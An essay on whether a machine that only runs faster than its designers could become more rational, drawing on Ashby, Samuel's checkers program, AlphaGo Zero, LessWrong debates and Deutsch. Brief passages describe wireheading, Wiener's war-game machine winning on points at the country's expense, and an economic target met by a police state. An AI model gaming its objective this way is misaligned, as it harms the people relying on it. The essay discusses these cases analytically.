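# Whether a machine that is only faster than its creators can become more rational than they are

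## The two arguments and the terms they use

Many writers on artificial intelligence expect machines to become better reasoners than people, and one of the most common reasons they give is speed. Electronic components switch far faster than neurons fire, so a machine that reproduced human thinking could do much more of it in a day. People disagree about whether the extra thinking would make the machine more rational than its designers. Some argue that a machine built from its designers' understanding of intelligence can only match their rationality, however fast it runs. Others reply that a faster machine finds and removes its mistakes sooner, and so overtakes its designers.

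Suppose engineers copy a medical researcher's mind into software and run the copy 1,000 times faster than the original, so that it gets about 1,000 years of thought in one calendar year. The researcher habitually trusts small clinical trials more than they deserve, and the copy starts with the same habit. Over those 1,000 years, the copy may work out how often small trials give misleading results and correct the habit. Or it may build an elaborate medical theory on small trials and still trust them too much.

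### Rationality, bias and speed

Epistemic rationality means forming beliefs that are coherent, fit the evidence and are well calibrated. Someone who gives a 60% chance to rain tomorrow and a 60% chance to no rain has incoherent beliefs. Beliefs are well calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Each condition is weak without the others. A conspiracy theory can be perfectly coherent and still fit the evidence poorly. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, even if they ignore all evidence about that day's weather.

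A bias is an error in the same direction across many cases, unlike random scatter. The researcher has a bias if her estimates of drug effects are consistently too high. If they are too high about as often as too low, and by similar amounts, her errors are scatter, and the average of many estimates will be close to the truth. Averaging doesn't remove a bias, because the errors don't cancel out.

Intelligence is distinct from rationality. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, adopts a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. True beliefs usually help with that, so intelligence and rationality overlap, but a gifted advocate may use that intelligence to build better defences for a false belief. Speed plausibly raises intelligence in this sense. A mind that runs only 10% faster gains more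 than a month every year, as Sotala points out, and that is enough to outcompete a mind with the same skills and resources. The faster mind could win even if both held the same false beliefs throughout.

A speed-only machine starts with the same reasoning methods and beliefs as its creators, but performs more steps in the same time. The copied researcher is a nearly pure example. A speed-only machine may later change its methods, as people do when they learn statistics or get into the habit of writing down their forecasts. The definition rules out any other initial advantage, such as a better architecture or better initial beliefs.

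Hardware can supply "more steps in the same time" either one after another or in parallel on many processors. Parallel steps do little to speed up a chain of reasoning in which each thought depends on the one before. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, under which n processors speed up a task by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n) if a fraction f of the work can run in parallel. With 95% of the work parallel, 1,000 processors give a speed-up of only about 20. Running the researcher 1,000 times faster therefore requires much faster serial hardware, or a mind whose work divides up almost completely. Otherwise, Sotala suggests, the spare processors might serve as something like a larger working memory, with more trains of thought going at once.

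Lastly, computation is the steps a reasoner performs, and data are the observations it receives. In one year the copy gets a thousand years of computation but only one year of new data. Let R(c, d) be how rational a reasoner has become after c years of thinking and d years of observing. After t calendar years, the original is at R(t, t) and the copy is at R(1000t, t). The copy is ahead only if R rises with c while d stays fixed. R could instead stay flat, in which case the copy repeats itself, or fall, if long reflection mainly entrenches favourite theories. R could also rise and then level off. The copy would then reach the plateau first, and the original would reach it later, given enough time and data. Someone who calls the copy "more rational" and someone who calls it "only further along" might both be describing this last case.

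### Faster minds and better minds

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, questioned the value of speed alone in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. He clearly expected them to answer no. He also allowed that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up, but the improvement would then come from the rewiring.

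The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the summary of his third chapter in *Superintelligence 5*, a guide written that year for an online reading group, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that humans cannot manage in practice, and it need not be faster at anything. The guide compares this with baking, where one can improve by making the same cake in less time or by making a better cake.

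Bostrom also separates what a kind of superintelligence can do directly from what it can do indirectly, by first building something else. Fast minds and better minds are directly good at different tasks, but they have the same indirect reach because each could eventually produce the other. If that is right, a machine that starts out only faster than its creators could use its extra centuries to design a better reasoner or to become one.

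Vinge's dog is the obvious counterexample, since a dog that thought faster would still design nothing. The question is whether a human mind compares to some better reasoner as a dog's mind compares to ours. People differ from dogs in at least one relevant way, since they examine their own methods of reasoning and sometimes replace them, which dogs, as far as anyone can tell, do not do. This difference would be decisive under the physicist David Deutsch's universality thesis, which holds that every mind able to create explanations can create the same range of them. Without some such thesis, the dog example is a reason to doubt that speed is enough, but it doesn't prove that more is needed.

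### The premises

The inheritance argument, stripped down, goes like this:

1. Designers build the machine out of their own understanding of how to reason.
2. They can transmit to it only what they understand. (Disputed.)
3. Their understanding has errors and gaps, so the machine starts with those errors and gaps.
4. Greater speed multiplies the steps the machine performs, and leaves its methods and starting beliefs as they were.
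5. So the machine is only as rational as its designers, however fast it runs.

The self-correction argument starts from the same machine:

1. The machine begins with its creators' methods, beliefs and errors, and performs many more steps than they do in the same time.
2. Its errors, or enough of them, are of a kind that computation removes. (Disputed.)
3. It can recognise them as errors, using the methods that it has. (Disputed.)
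4. It has something to test itself against. (Disputed.)
5. So within a year it removes errors that its creators would take centuries to remove, and becomes more rational than they are.

The two arguments disagree about less than one might expect. A defender of self-correction can accept that the machine starts with all of its creators' faults. The inheritance argument has a gap between its last two lines. Speed does not by itself alter a method, but the conclusion also requires that the machine will not alter its own methods while it runs, and people do alter theirs. A defender of the inheritance argument therefore has to add that the inherited errors are of a kind that survives reflection. The disagreement is then about the disputed premises of the self-correction argument.

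The premise that designers can transmit only what they understand faces a different objection. Engineers could in principle copy the researcher's brain in fine detail without understanding how she thinks, and the copy would have skills that neither she nor they could explain. This gives the other side little support, though, because the copy would still start out exactly as rational as she is, even if the premise is false. The premise matters more for machines that people design from scratch or train.

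To test itself usefully, a reasoner needs an outside check, meaning one whose result does not depend on the reasoner's own judgment. Game results and machine-checked proofs are outside checks. For the medical researcher, the check would be a large trial in which the patients either recover or do not. The copy could go through the archives, compare early small trials with the large ones that followed, and count how often the promising results held up, all in very little calendar time. But if its trust in small trials also determines which later trials it considers sound, the archive is no longer an outside check.

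### The dispute on LessWrong

Contributors to LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, have argued over this question in scattered discussions. Elliot Temple, who posts there as curi, took the sceptical side in the discussion under his April 2011 post *Popperian Decision making*. Temple follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows by guesses and criticism, never by justification. In the procedure his post describes, you suggest any ideas you like, criticise them freely, reject every idea that has drawn a criticism, and act on the one that is left. If two or more survive, you reject them all, because none includes an explanation of what is wrong with the others. If none survives, you think of more ideas or lower your ambitions until a proposal stands.

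In the comments, Temple wrote that no algorithm automatically arrives at rational beliefs, and concluded that "AIs will not be more rational than people." He thought they might lack a few peculiarly human flaws, such as worrying about being fat, but saw no particular reason to expect correct ideas instead. He compared them to children left on a desert island to form their own culture, who would escape some of our mistakes and make new ones. He thought the rationality of AIs, like that of the next generation, would depend mainly on how well somebody educated them.

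Temple's argument differs from the similar inheritance argument in two ways. According to the inheritance argument, the machine will inherit its designers' mistakes through its design. Temple predicted different mistakes, and he located the inheritance in upbringing. He claimed only that there is no reason to expect an improvement, which leaves open whether the island children would do better than their parents, worse, or equally well.

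The first reply on this point was that Temple had assumed too much about machines nobody had yet built. The commenter wrote that an AI's rationality will depend on its mind design, that its designers decide whether it has built-in biases, and that even a biased AI might be orders of magnitude more rational than a human. Another participant added that it might equally be orders of magnitude less rational. For a machine with a new architecture, the reply seems right to both methodological sceptics and enthusiasts, but it leaves the outcome open. It doesn't settle the question for a speed-only machine, which has the same mind design as its creators.

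Temple responded by asking in what sense an AI could have a built-in bias if it can create any knowledge that any other mind can create. When a commenter objected that humans have biases whatever their powers, he replied that a bias cannot matter much in the long term, since "We can change it." But if minds overcome biases by learning, a mind that learns more per year should overcome them sooner, which is most of what the self-correction argument requires. Temple could still hold that people will eventually become as rational as the machine, but he would be conceding that the machine gets there first.

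In the sharpest objection in the thread, a commenter imagined two programs. One approves of any idea containing exactly five instances of the letter "e" and criticises all others, and the other approves only of ideas on blue paper. Together they could follow Temple's procedure without error, and they would settle on the first five-"e" idea that turned up on blue paper. The commenter concluded that finding the truth depends entirely on the standards by which a reasoner criticises, which the procedure takes for granted. The objection was meant for Popper, but it is equally a problem for anyone who relies on speed, because running the two programs 1,000 times faster would only make them settle on the same idea sooner.

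Temple returned to the subject in *Questions about AGI's Importance*, which he had posted by the start of November 2017. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can think about any subject, as people can.) He asked why anyone should expect AGIs to think better than humans, and whether there was an argument that human thinking problems come mainly from hardware. One commenter answered that evolution selects for survival and reproduction, not for good thinking, and tends to get stuck on designs that are better only than similar ones, so engineers should be able to improve on it. Another said that brain signals travel at about a millionth of the speed of light and that an AI would think over 10,000 times faster than a human, a figure the commenter called an arbitrary conservative lower bound. This commenter also expected the AI to be qualitatively smarter, because a far better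 algorithm than evolution would build its software.

The reply was that a calculator adds large numbers much faster than a person does, yet nobody calls it smarter for that, and that no one had any idea what a superior algorithm might look like. The calculator is a good answer to the bare figure of 10,000, since a speed means little until one knows what is running at that speed, but it is a poor answer to the case of the copied researcher, because everything she does gets faster, including her doubts and second thoughts. The appeal to a superior algorithm drops the claim that speed alone is enough and relies on a better design.

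A contributor to another LessWrong discussion, *What if you are wrong?*, puts the sceptical view more bluntly, arguing that humans are already universal creators of knowledge and that robots cannot go a level higher because there is no higher level. This argument from a ceiling would apply even to a machine whose designers had passed on far more than they understood, but it does not establish how far below the ceiling people are now.

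### The case for self-correction

Sotala gives the more careful version of the optimistic case. He says some human biases are rules of thumb that fail in a modern environment, and others are the best a brain can do with limited computing resources. A digital mind might overcome most of them by rewriting its algorithms or using its growing resources. In his example, people unwittingly substitute an easy question for a hard one. When asked how much a company will have grown in five years, they answer based on how fast it has grown so far and overlook reasons the growth might stop. They can take those reasons into account only by thinking about them explicitly, which they don't do automatically.

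Speed alone could plausibly help here. A copy of the researcher with a thousand times as long for every question would have time to think explicitly about each one. It would still have to notice that the quick answer was unsafe, or adopt a rule of never trusting quick answers.

Sotala cites work by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West as evidence that limited computation causes some human errors. They found in 1998 that people with higher general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as having been predictable. The finding gives the claim some support, but the support is limited because people differ in much besides the amount of computation their brains perform. It does not show what would happen to one person's overconfidence if the same brain ran faster.

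Sotala also discusses errors that speed seems much less likely to fix. People may have evolved to hold beliefs that are socially useful whether or not they are true, and to invent reasonable-sounding explanations for their first emotional reactions. With more time to think, a mind like that may well produce more convincing justifications. For these errors, Sotala proposes a mind that lacks the bias, which is a difference in design rather than speed.

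His other main resource is experiment. A digital mind could make thousands or even millions of copies of itself, alter each one slightly, test them extensively and delete those that did not improve. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made a related case in their 2012 paper on the intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines design ever better machines. In a LessWrong discussion of a draft of that paper, a commenter described how such testing might work. The machine would collect puzzles with known solutions and run slightly different versions of itself on the same puzzle from the same starting state. Psychologists cannot do this with people, whose condition varies between sessions in ways experimenters cannot control.

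Testing the machine on problems with known solutions is probably the best answer to the example of the blue paper, because the solutions, if correct, provide a standard other than the machine's own taste. The test works only where somebody has the solutions. Medical questions that large trials have since settled, for example, would expose the researcher's faith in small trials. For questions in philosophy or about the distant future, it is hard to see what solutions could be used.

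Self-editing can also go wrong in a way that hides the damage. Sotala describes wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it is not. An uploaded person (a human mind copied into software) might relieve the stress of friends dying by giving themselves the delusion that those friends are still alive. The person may then no longer want to correct the delusion.

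Copying and editing are advantages separate from speed, and Sotala makes the benefits of editing depend on how easy it is to understand and modify digital minds. A mind must know its own architecture well enough to tell which changes to itself make sense. An AGI might have been designed to modify itself and could read its own design documents. An upload might know no more about its workings than neuroscientists know about the brain, so the researcher's copy, the clearest case of a speed-only machine, would be among the worst placed to rewrite itself. It could still try changes systematically and keep those that helped, which Sotala expects to be possible but slower.

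## Whether designers can build more than they understand

The premise that designers can transmit only what they understand is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the Engine had no pretensions to originate anything, and that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform." A person can know how to order a calculation without knowing its result. Anyone who remembers long division, for example, can order a machine to find the thousandth decimal digit of 1/1,733, though almost nobody knows that digit. Lovelace's remark therefore doesn't imply that a machine's abilities stop where its designers' knowledge stops, although people who quote her often read it that way.

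Alan Turing answered Lovelace in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He replied to the claim that machines can never surprise us by saying that they often surprised him, usually because he had calculated too little or too carelessly to know what to expect. He thought people believed otherwise because they assumed that a mind which learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. This is a good answer to the claim that machines can produce nothing new, but it does little to weaken the inheritance argument, because the designers supplied the premises from which the surprises follow. If a premise is wrong, many of the surprises will be wrong too.

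Turing's proposal for learning machines is a stronger objection to the premise. He suggested writing a program like a child's mind and educating it, partly with rewards and punishments, and he remarked that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil. He compared the search for a good child program to evolution, with changes to the program corresponding to mutations and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. The designers don't have to understand how the finished mind reasons, but they still have to judge which version is better, and that judgment may have the same faults as the rest of their thinking.

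### Ashby's chess player

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made the question more precise in a 1952 paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* It was already fairly clear that a machine might win. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) acknowledged that a chess computer could well defeat the designer of its program. A typical chess program looks ahead a number of moves, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move that leads to the best score it can force. A machine that scores positions exactly as its designer does, but looks several moves further, will often beat him. The designer could find the same moves himself on paper, given several weeks. Ashby excluded this kind of win by limiting the machine to the designer's look-ahead,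 so that it could win only by judging positions better.

Suppose a game-playing machine's designer looks three moves ahead and scores positions by some rule. A machine that is only faster starts with the same rule but looks, say, nine moves ahead. Ashby asks whether a machine that looks three moves ahead, like its designer, can come to use a better rule than any the designer knows. Someone who relies on speed has to show that a player can use the extra look-ahead to get from the designer's rule to the better one.

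Ashby set out his general answer in a later essay, *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, which appears with an editor's introduction in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of his collected writings. The essay responds to a critic who says that a device can select only what its designer made it select, "so it can do no more than he can." Ashby replies that any long enough random sequence contains every answer. He calculates that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, if their turns to left and right are read as a code, spell out a given 13-symbol equation more than 100,000 times a second. A child who doodles may write a true equation, but will write false ones just as readily. On this view, ideas are easy to produce, and intelligence consists in selecting among them.

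The machine therefore needs a test. Ashby couples the system that generates candidates to a second system that can come to rest only when a specified condition holds. Until then, the second system keeps disturbing the generator, forcing it to produce another candidate. If the process eventually settles, it settles on a candidate that meets the condition. The designer chooses the condition and the coupling but never has to think of the candidate. For chess, the candidates would be ways of scoring positions, and the test would be winning games. The machine would alter its scoring at random and keep the alterations that win, and nobody would have to know why they win.

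Ashby measures the gain in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Suppose he knows two plumbers and decides to call one of them, which is a choice of one bit. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a choice of about 15.6 bits. His small selection has set off a larger one, much as a stoker's shovelling releases far more energy than his muscles supply. Ashby had also built the Homeostat, a device that searched about 300,000 random combinations of settings for one that kept four needles stable at their central positions. He had not foreseen which combinations would work. The Homeostat is a real example of the mechanism, although a designer could also work out how to keep four needles centred.

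One objection is that random search takes too long, and Ashby spends half the essay on it. Suppose a solution has 1,000 components with 100 possibilities each. Testing every combination at one a second would take about 10^1993 years. A machine a trillion times faster would still need about 10^1981 years, which Ashby calls practically no change at all. But if the machine could test each component separately, it would need only 100,000 tests and could finish in a little over a day at the original speed. Ashby thought many real problems had enough structure of this kind to be manageable, though he claimed only that success was "not impossible."

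### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, spent years of his spare time teaching a computer to play checkers (draughts). In 1959 he reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a program could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to play better than the person who wrote it.

Samuel's checkers program could not search the whole game. He estimated that a complete search would involve about 10^40 choices of move and take 10^21 centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. The program normally looked ahead at least three moves and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features, such as how freely each side could move. For the version that learned to generalise, Samuel supplied a list of 38 features in addition to the count of pieces. The program used 16 of them at a time and had to find the weights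 itself, including whether each feature counted for or against a position.

Samuel's only measure of a position was then the weighted sum he wanted to improve, a difficulty that faces anyone who tries to improve their own judgment. He got around this by using look-ahead. A crude score matters less the further ahead the program calculates, because by then one side may have won a piece or even the game. So the program compared the score it had given a position with the score it got by looking ahead from the position one move later. If the later score was higher, it shifted weight towards the features that had favoured the position.

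For self-play, Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, and Beta kept the same weights throughout a game. When Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's scoring rule. After Alpha lost three times, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's rule, in case Alpha was stuck on one that no small change could improve.

In Ashby's terms, the program used look-ahead to improve its scoring rule, and the better rule made all its later look-ahead more useful. So the extra steps changed the method, contrary to the inheritance argument, and during self-play they did so without new data from outside the machine. The program could do this because Samuel had left the weights open to revision and provided a procedure for revising them.

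Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, used the checkers programs in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) to attack the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. He wrote that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers." He admitted that the programs drew on a rigid list of factors and played endgames clumsily because they used the same strategy at every stage, but he saw originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy. He also argued, more modestly, that a machine no more intelligent than people can outdo them at a task through speed and precision alone, and that people may not work out how it did so until long after it has finished.

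Samuel, who wrote the program, disagreed in a reply in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* quotes part of it. He argued that a machine has no will and that, except for occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in." In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by the programmer's rules.

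As far as I can tell from the two texts, the men had no disagreement about what the program did.

Samuel supplied the rules, the goal, the list of features and the procedure for adjusting the weights, but he did not know what the weights would be. His claim is true if "put in" covers everything that follows from what a designer supplies. But in that sense, someone who writes down the axioms of geometry has put in every theorem, including those nobody has proved, so the claim no longer implies that a machine can only match its designers. If "put in" covers only what the designer knew, the weights are a counterexample. Samuel's reply was mostly about will and intention, where his claim is easier to defend than it would be for skill.

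The program was still a modest player. Samuel rated a version that only memorised positions as a rather better-than-average novice, and in 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played by mail against a later version. By outplaying Samuel, the program refuted the general claim that no machine can outplay its author, but it did not show how far beyond human judgment such a method could go.

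### AlphaGo Zero

Samuel had tried and failed to score positions without the usual checkers concepts. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, succeeded at something very similar. David Silver and colleagues, who described it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), gave the program the rules of Go, including how the winner is decided, and a neural network with random initial settings, but no human games or list of strategic features.

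For any position, the network produces a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. A search then explores possible continuations, with 1,600 simulations per move during training, and returns an improved set of probabilities, π. The program plays itself to the end of the game in this way and records the result, z, as −1 or +1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

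(z − v)² − Σ π log p

together with a small penalty on large parameters. The squared term pulls the estimate towards the result of the game. The other term pulls the network's immediate choice of move towards the choice it reached after searching. A search that starts from the adjusted network is usually better than the last one, so the program can repeat the cycle. Samuel had used look-ahead to correct quick judgments in much the same way, but AlphaGo Zero could form its own features, and it also learned from how each game ended.

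After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Lee had first learned from human games, but it also had a different network design, so the score exaggerates how much learning from human games held it back. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison, since it used much the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero and differed mainly in starting from human data and hand-made features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training, beat it by 89 games to 11.

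Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same architecture to predict the moves in expert human games. It remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours of starting to learn. The self-taught network was also better at predicting who would win professional games. If a machine could only absorb its designers' understanding, we would expect the network that agreed more with human experts to be the better player.

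The researchers measured playing strength on the Elo scale, on which a player with a 200-point lead should win about 75% of games. With search, AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185. Its network alone, playing the move to which it assigned the highest probability, rated 3,055. AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that did search and that beat the professional European champion Fan Hui in 2015, rated 3,144. The network played at roughly that level without looking any moves ahead, whereas Ashby had allowed his machine as much look-ahead as its designer.

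The other 2,130 points came from search. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Training had given the network much of the benefit of looking ahead, but the program still needed to search before each move to play at a superhuman level.

AlphaGo Zero started with random play and none of its designers' beliefs about Go, so it was not a speed-only machine and had no inherited mistakes to remove. The result is strong evidence against the premise about transmission, but much weaker evidence about whether a fast copy of a Go player would shed that player's bad habits. Superhuman strength also does not rule out errors, since people have beaten later superhuman Go programs by exploiting their faults.

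### What designers still have to get right

To build their machines, Samuel, Ashby and the DeepMind researchers had to understand a process of learning and a test of success, but not the solutions the machines would find. For checkers and Go, the test is easy to state, because the rules determine who has won. Samuel chose checkers partly because it has a definite goal and definite, known rules, and he noted that many economically important problems have no such rules. Beliefs in general have none either. One can score a weather forecast the next day, but no rule determines who has won an argument about the causes of a war. A language model in its initial training learns to predict what people wrote, whether or not it was true.

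A defender of the inheritance argument can therefore make a narrower and better claim, that the machine inherits its designers' limits through their choice of the learning process and the test. Samuel, for example, fixed the sign of the term for piece advantage by hand. He observed in his paper that with the sign reversed, more learning would only make the program better at "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces.

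Outside games, the mistake would be harder to notice. Wiener imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may sacrifice the country's survival to win on points. Ashby suggested that a machine for solving economic problems should aim for fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than 10 violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family, but a sufficiently brutal police state could meet all three conditions.

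Learning is also limited by the learner's hypothesis class, the set of possible answers it can consider. Samuel's program could choose only among scoring rules made from the features he had listed. He said he had been unable to define some concepts that checkers experts seemed to use, so the program had to do without them. He wanted it to generate its own features but had found no satisfactory way to make it do so. A neural network such as AlphaGo Zero's has a far larger hypothesis class, which its designers don't have to list, though they still determine it by choosing the architecture.

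In 1981, Samuel commented on a paper that Wiener had written in 1952, before Wiener became alarmed about automation. Wiener had concluded that the dangers of the machine were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings." Samuel said computers were a million times as fast as the brain, and he thought Wiener's conclusion was still valid. He evidently saw no conflict between that conclusion and having written a program that could outplay him.

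There needn't be one, but the defender has already conceded a lot. Under the original premise, the designers' understanding limited everything the machine could know, whereas under the revised one it limits only what they can test for and the range of answers the machine can consider. People can often recognise a good answer they could never have found. The DeepMind researchers may have held many false beliefs about good opening play, but these didn't matter as long as they correctly specified how to count the score. Similarly, the medical researcher can tell that patients have recovered without knowing beforehand which drug would cure them.

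The revised premise is strongest when the designers' mistake is built into the test. Suppose the researcher builds a machine to assess medical evidence and rewards it for agreeing with her about which studies are sound. Her excessive trust in small trials is then part of the test, and a faster machine will learn it sooner. If she instead rewards the machine for predicting the results of large trials, her mistake about small ones does much less damage. She has to recognize that the second test is better, but she can do that without first discovering that she trusts small trials too much.

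Could the machine choose a better test for itself? Wiener described chess as having several levels of decision, from tactics to strategy to how much of the past a player should consult when choosing a strategy. Each level requires a longer record of games than the one below. He saw no definite limit to the levels that machines might reach, but he expected that for a long time there would be some level at which the brain was better. He also thought that searching for the best policy at all levels at once could lead only to confusion. For a machine designed from scratch, the defender can argue that the inherited limits lie at the highest level the machine can revise. The copied researcher, however, can question her own standards at every level the original can. If she fails to correct them in 1,000 years, the reason can't be that her engineers didn't understand how she thinks.

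## Whether general minds differ only in speed and memory

The copied researcher can question any of her standards, but this helps her little unless she can also think of better ones. According to the universality thesis of David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, she can in principle think of anything that any other mind could. If he is right, the copy starts with no permanent limits on what she can think of, and no machine will ever have ideas that are beyond people in the way that human ideas are beyond Vinge's dog. Temple relied on this thesis for his prediction about AIs.

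### From universal computers to universal minds

In 1936 Turing described an idealised computer that can, with the right program, perform any computation that any other computer can perform. Such a computer is universal, and it needs only a few elementary operations and as much memory as the task requires.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that universality tends to arrive in a jump. One of his examples is written numbers. A system that needs a new symbol for every larger unit eventually runs out, whereas ten digits and a rule about their positions can represent any whole number. Deutsch expects minds to be similar. He guesses that every true AI will be a general-purpose explainer, as people are, though he only tentatively assumes that there are no levels in between.

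In *David Deutsch*, an interview for his podcast, Patel asked Deutsch why AIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Deutsch answered that brains are already universal computers, so speed and memory are their only hardware limits, and people can adopt whatever technology makes a machine faster. The remaining question is whether software limits us. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some concepts may be beyond us, as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replied that if an alien brain had a special part for such concepts, that part would be a computer that sends signals and adjusts chemicals. He said an artificial device could compute the same signals, and surgeons could connect it to a human brain. In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he concludes that human brains can think anything an AGI can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity",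 and that technology can equalise both.

Deutsch can therefore accept what Vinge wrote about the dog. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if somebody made intricate enough changes to its neurons. Running apes and dogs faster achieves nothing because they lack the program for a human mind, which people already have.

The hardware argument is much stronger than the software one. Turing proved that his computer was universal by describing it in full and showing how it could imitate any other. Nobody has done the same for a program that creates explanations. Deutsch himself says universal hardware isn't enough, since chess engines and chatbots run on it and, in his view, create no explanations. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview from September 2025, he called AGI the one kind of program that we don't understand even in principle, and said he saw no sign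 of it yet. If nobody has a theory of such programs, nobody can check whether they can all create the same range of explanations.

David Deutsch has agreed that a future GPT-8 would convince him it had the program for general intelligence if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it reached the solution. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put this example to him, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. Until a machine does something of the kind, Deutsch regards AI systems as tools, and the thesis that general minds differ only in speed and memory implies nothing about how accurate a tool can be.

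Deutsch's case for the software half is that the alternatives are bad explanations. He argues in the book that if we could never understand something, even with unlimited speed and memory, then part of the world would be inexplicable, and that believing this is like believing in the supernatural. This doesn't seem to follow. The same fact could be explicable to one mind and not to another, without anything supernatural, if the two had different concepts. The argument from the artificial device is better because its only premise is that brains are physical. It shows that a person could grasp the alien's concept after an operation, though someone would first have to design the device. It doesn't show that she could grasp the concept by thinking.

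### Conjecture and criticism

Temple and Deutsch both take their theory of knowledge from Popper. Deutsch illustrates it with a learner who watches an elder cut a groove in a piece of wood and fill it with dry kindling. To copy the elder, the learner must guess what the groove is for. Most first guesses are wrong, so the learner also needs ways to criticise them, and thinking of a good criticism takes as much creativity as thinking of the guess. Deutsch argues that every thinking thing, biological or artificial, has to create knowledge this way.

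He considers Bayesian updating inadequate for the purpose. A Bayesian reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability and adjusts the probabilities as evidence comes in, so it can choose among the hypotheses it already has but never adds a new one. A Bayesian could reply that inventing hypotheses and weighing them are separate jobs, and that updating was meant only for weighing. Philosophers dispute much else in Popper's theory, and a reviewer in *Physics Today* thought that the treatment of 20th-century philosophy in *The Beginning of Infinity* came close to caricature.

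Temple's claim that no algorithm automatically arrives at rational beliefs follows fairly directly. Deutsch explained why in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker that Walker moderated. In the strict mathematical sense, an algorithm must halt once it has computed the function it was designed for. A physicist who works on a problem for a year may come back with a solution, with nothing, or with an argument that the problem is insoluble. She is running a program, but no theorem guarantees that it will end with the right answer.

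No method of reasoning guarantees success for people or machines, however fast they think. Some methods are still better than others, so the lack of a guarantee can't show that machines will be no more rational than people.

The emphasis on education has a similar source. Deutsch told Pinker that a universal machine could start with only an infinitesimal amount of built-in knowledge, and he writes that making an AGI would be much more like raising a child than like other programming. He would drop the usual technique of training a program to meet a testable objective, because an AGI has to be free to revise its objectives. If a mind starts out nearly empty, how rational it becomes depends on the ideas it encounters and on whether it learns to welcome criticism. But the copied researcher starts with her whole education, including the part that taught her to trust small trials.

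Deutsch and Temple also mean something different by rationality. For Deutsch, a mind becomes irrational when it obstructs its own thinking. He sees little use in attaching probabilities to factual beliefs, so he would not judge a mind by its calibration. Pinker objected, citing Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting, in which people who put numbers on their confidence regularly outperformed pundits with big ideas. Deutsch answered that people with really deep explanations are getting rich from them, so the pundits are a poor sample. He may be right about the pundits, but everyone in Tetlock's comparison was a universal explainer by Deutsch's standards, and some were right more often than others, apparently because of their methods.

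### Can a universal mind have a built-in bias?

In the 2011 exchange with Temple, a LessWrong commenter pictured each possible mind as a point in a space of designs. The commenter held that most of these minds, including human ones, have built-in biases because they use imperfect algorithms and rules of thumb. Temple replied that designs are either too simple to be minds or are complete minds that can do whatever any mind can do. He allowed a few exceptions, such as an enormous program with a stored response for every situation. He compared this with computers, saying that there are no half-computers.

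The commenter tried to describe a half-computer, a device that could return zero, add one to a number and pick out one of its inputs, but could not repeat an operation. The commenter thought it would compute most functions, but it can do little more than add a fixed number to an input. A better example of a half-computer is a device that can also repeat operations, but must fix the number of repetitions before it starts. It can add, multiply, take powers and compute nearly every function that people use in practice, but mathematicians have proved that it can't compute everything a universal computer can. Temple replied that the commenter's original device isn't a mind, because a mind can create knowledge about all kinds of subjects. That definition protects the claim from counterexamples, but it leaves open whether people have minds in that sense.

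Temple expected even a universal mind to start with temporary mistakes, and said that thinking has to tolerate them. Deutsch said much the same to Patel about genes. Genes may influence the mind's software, he said, but that doesn't mean the influence can't be changed: "It just means that it's there at the beginning."

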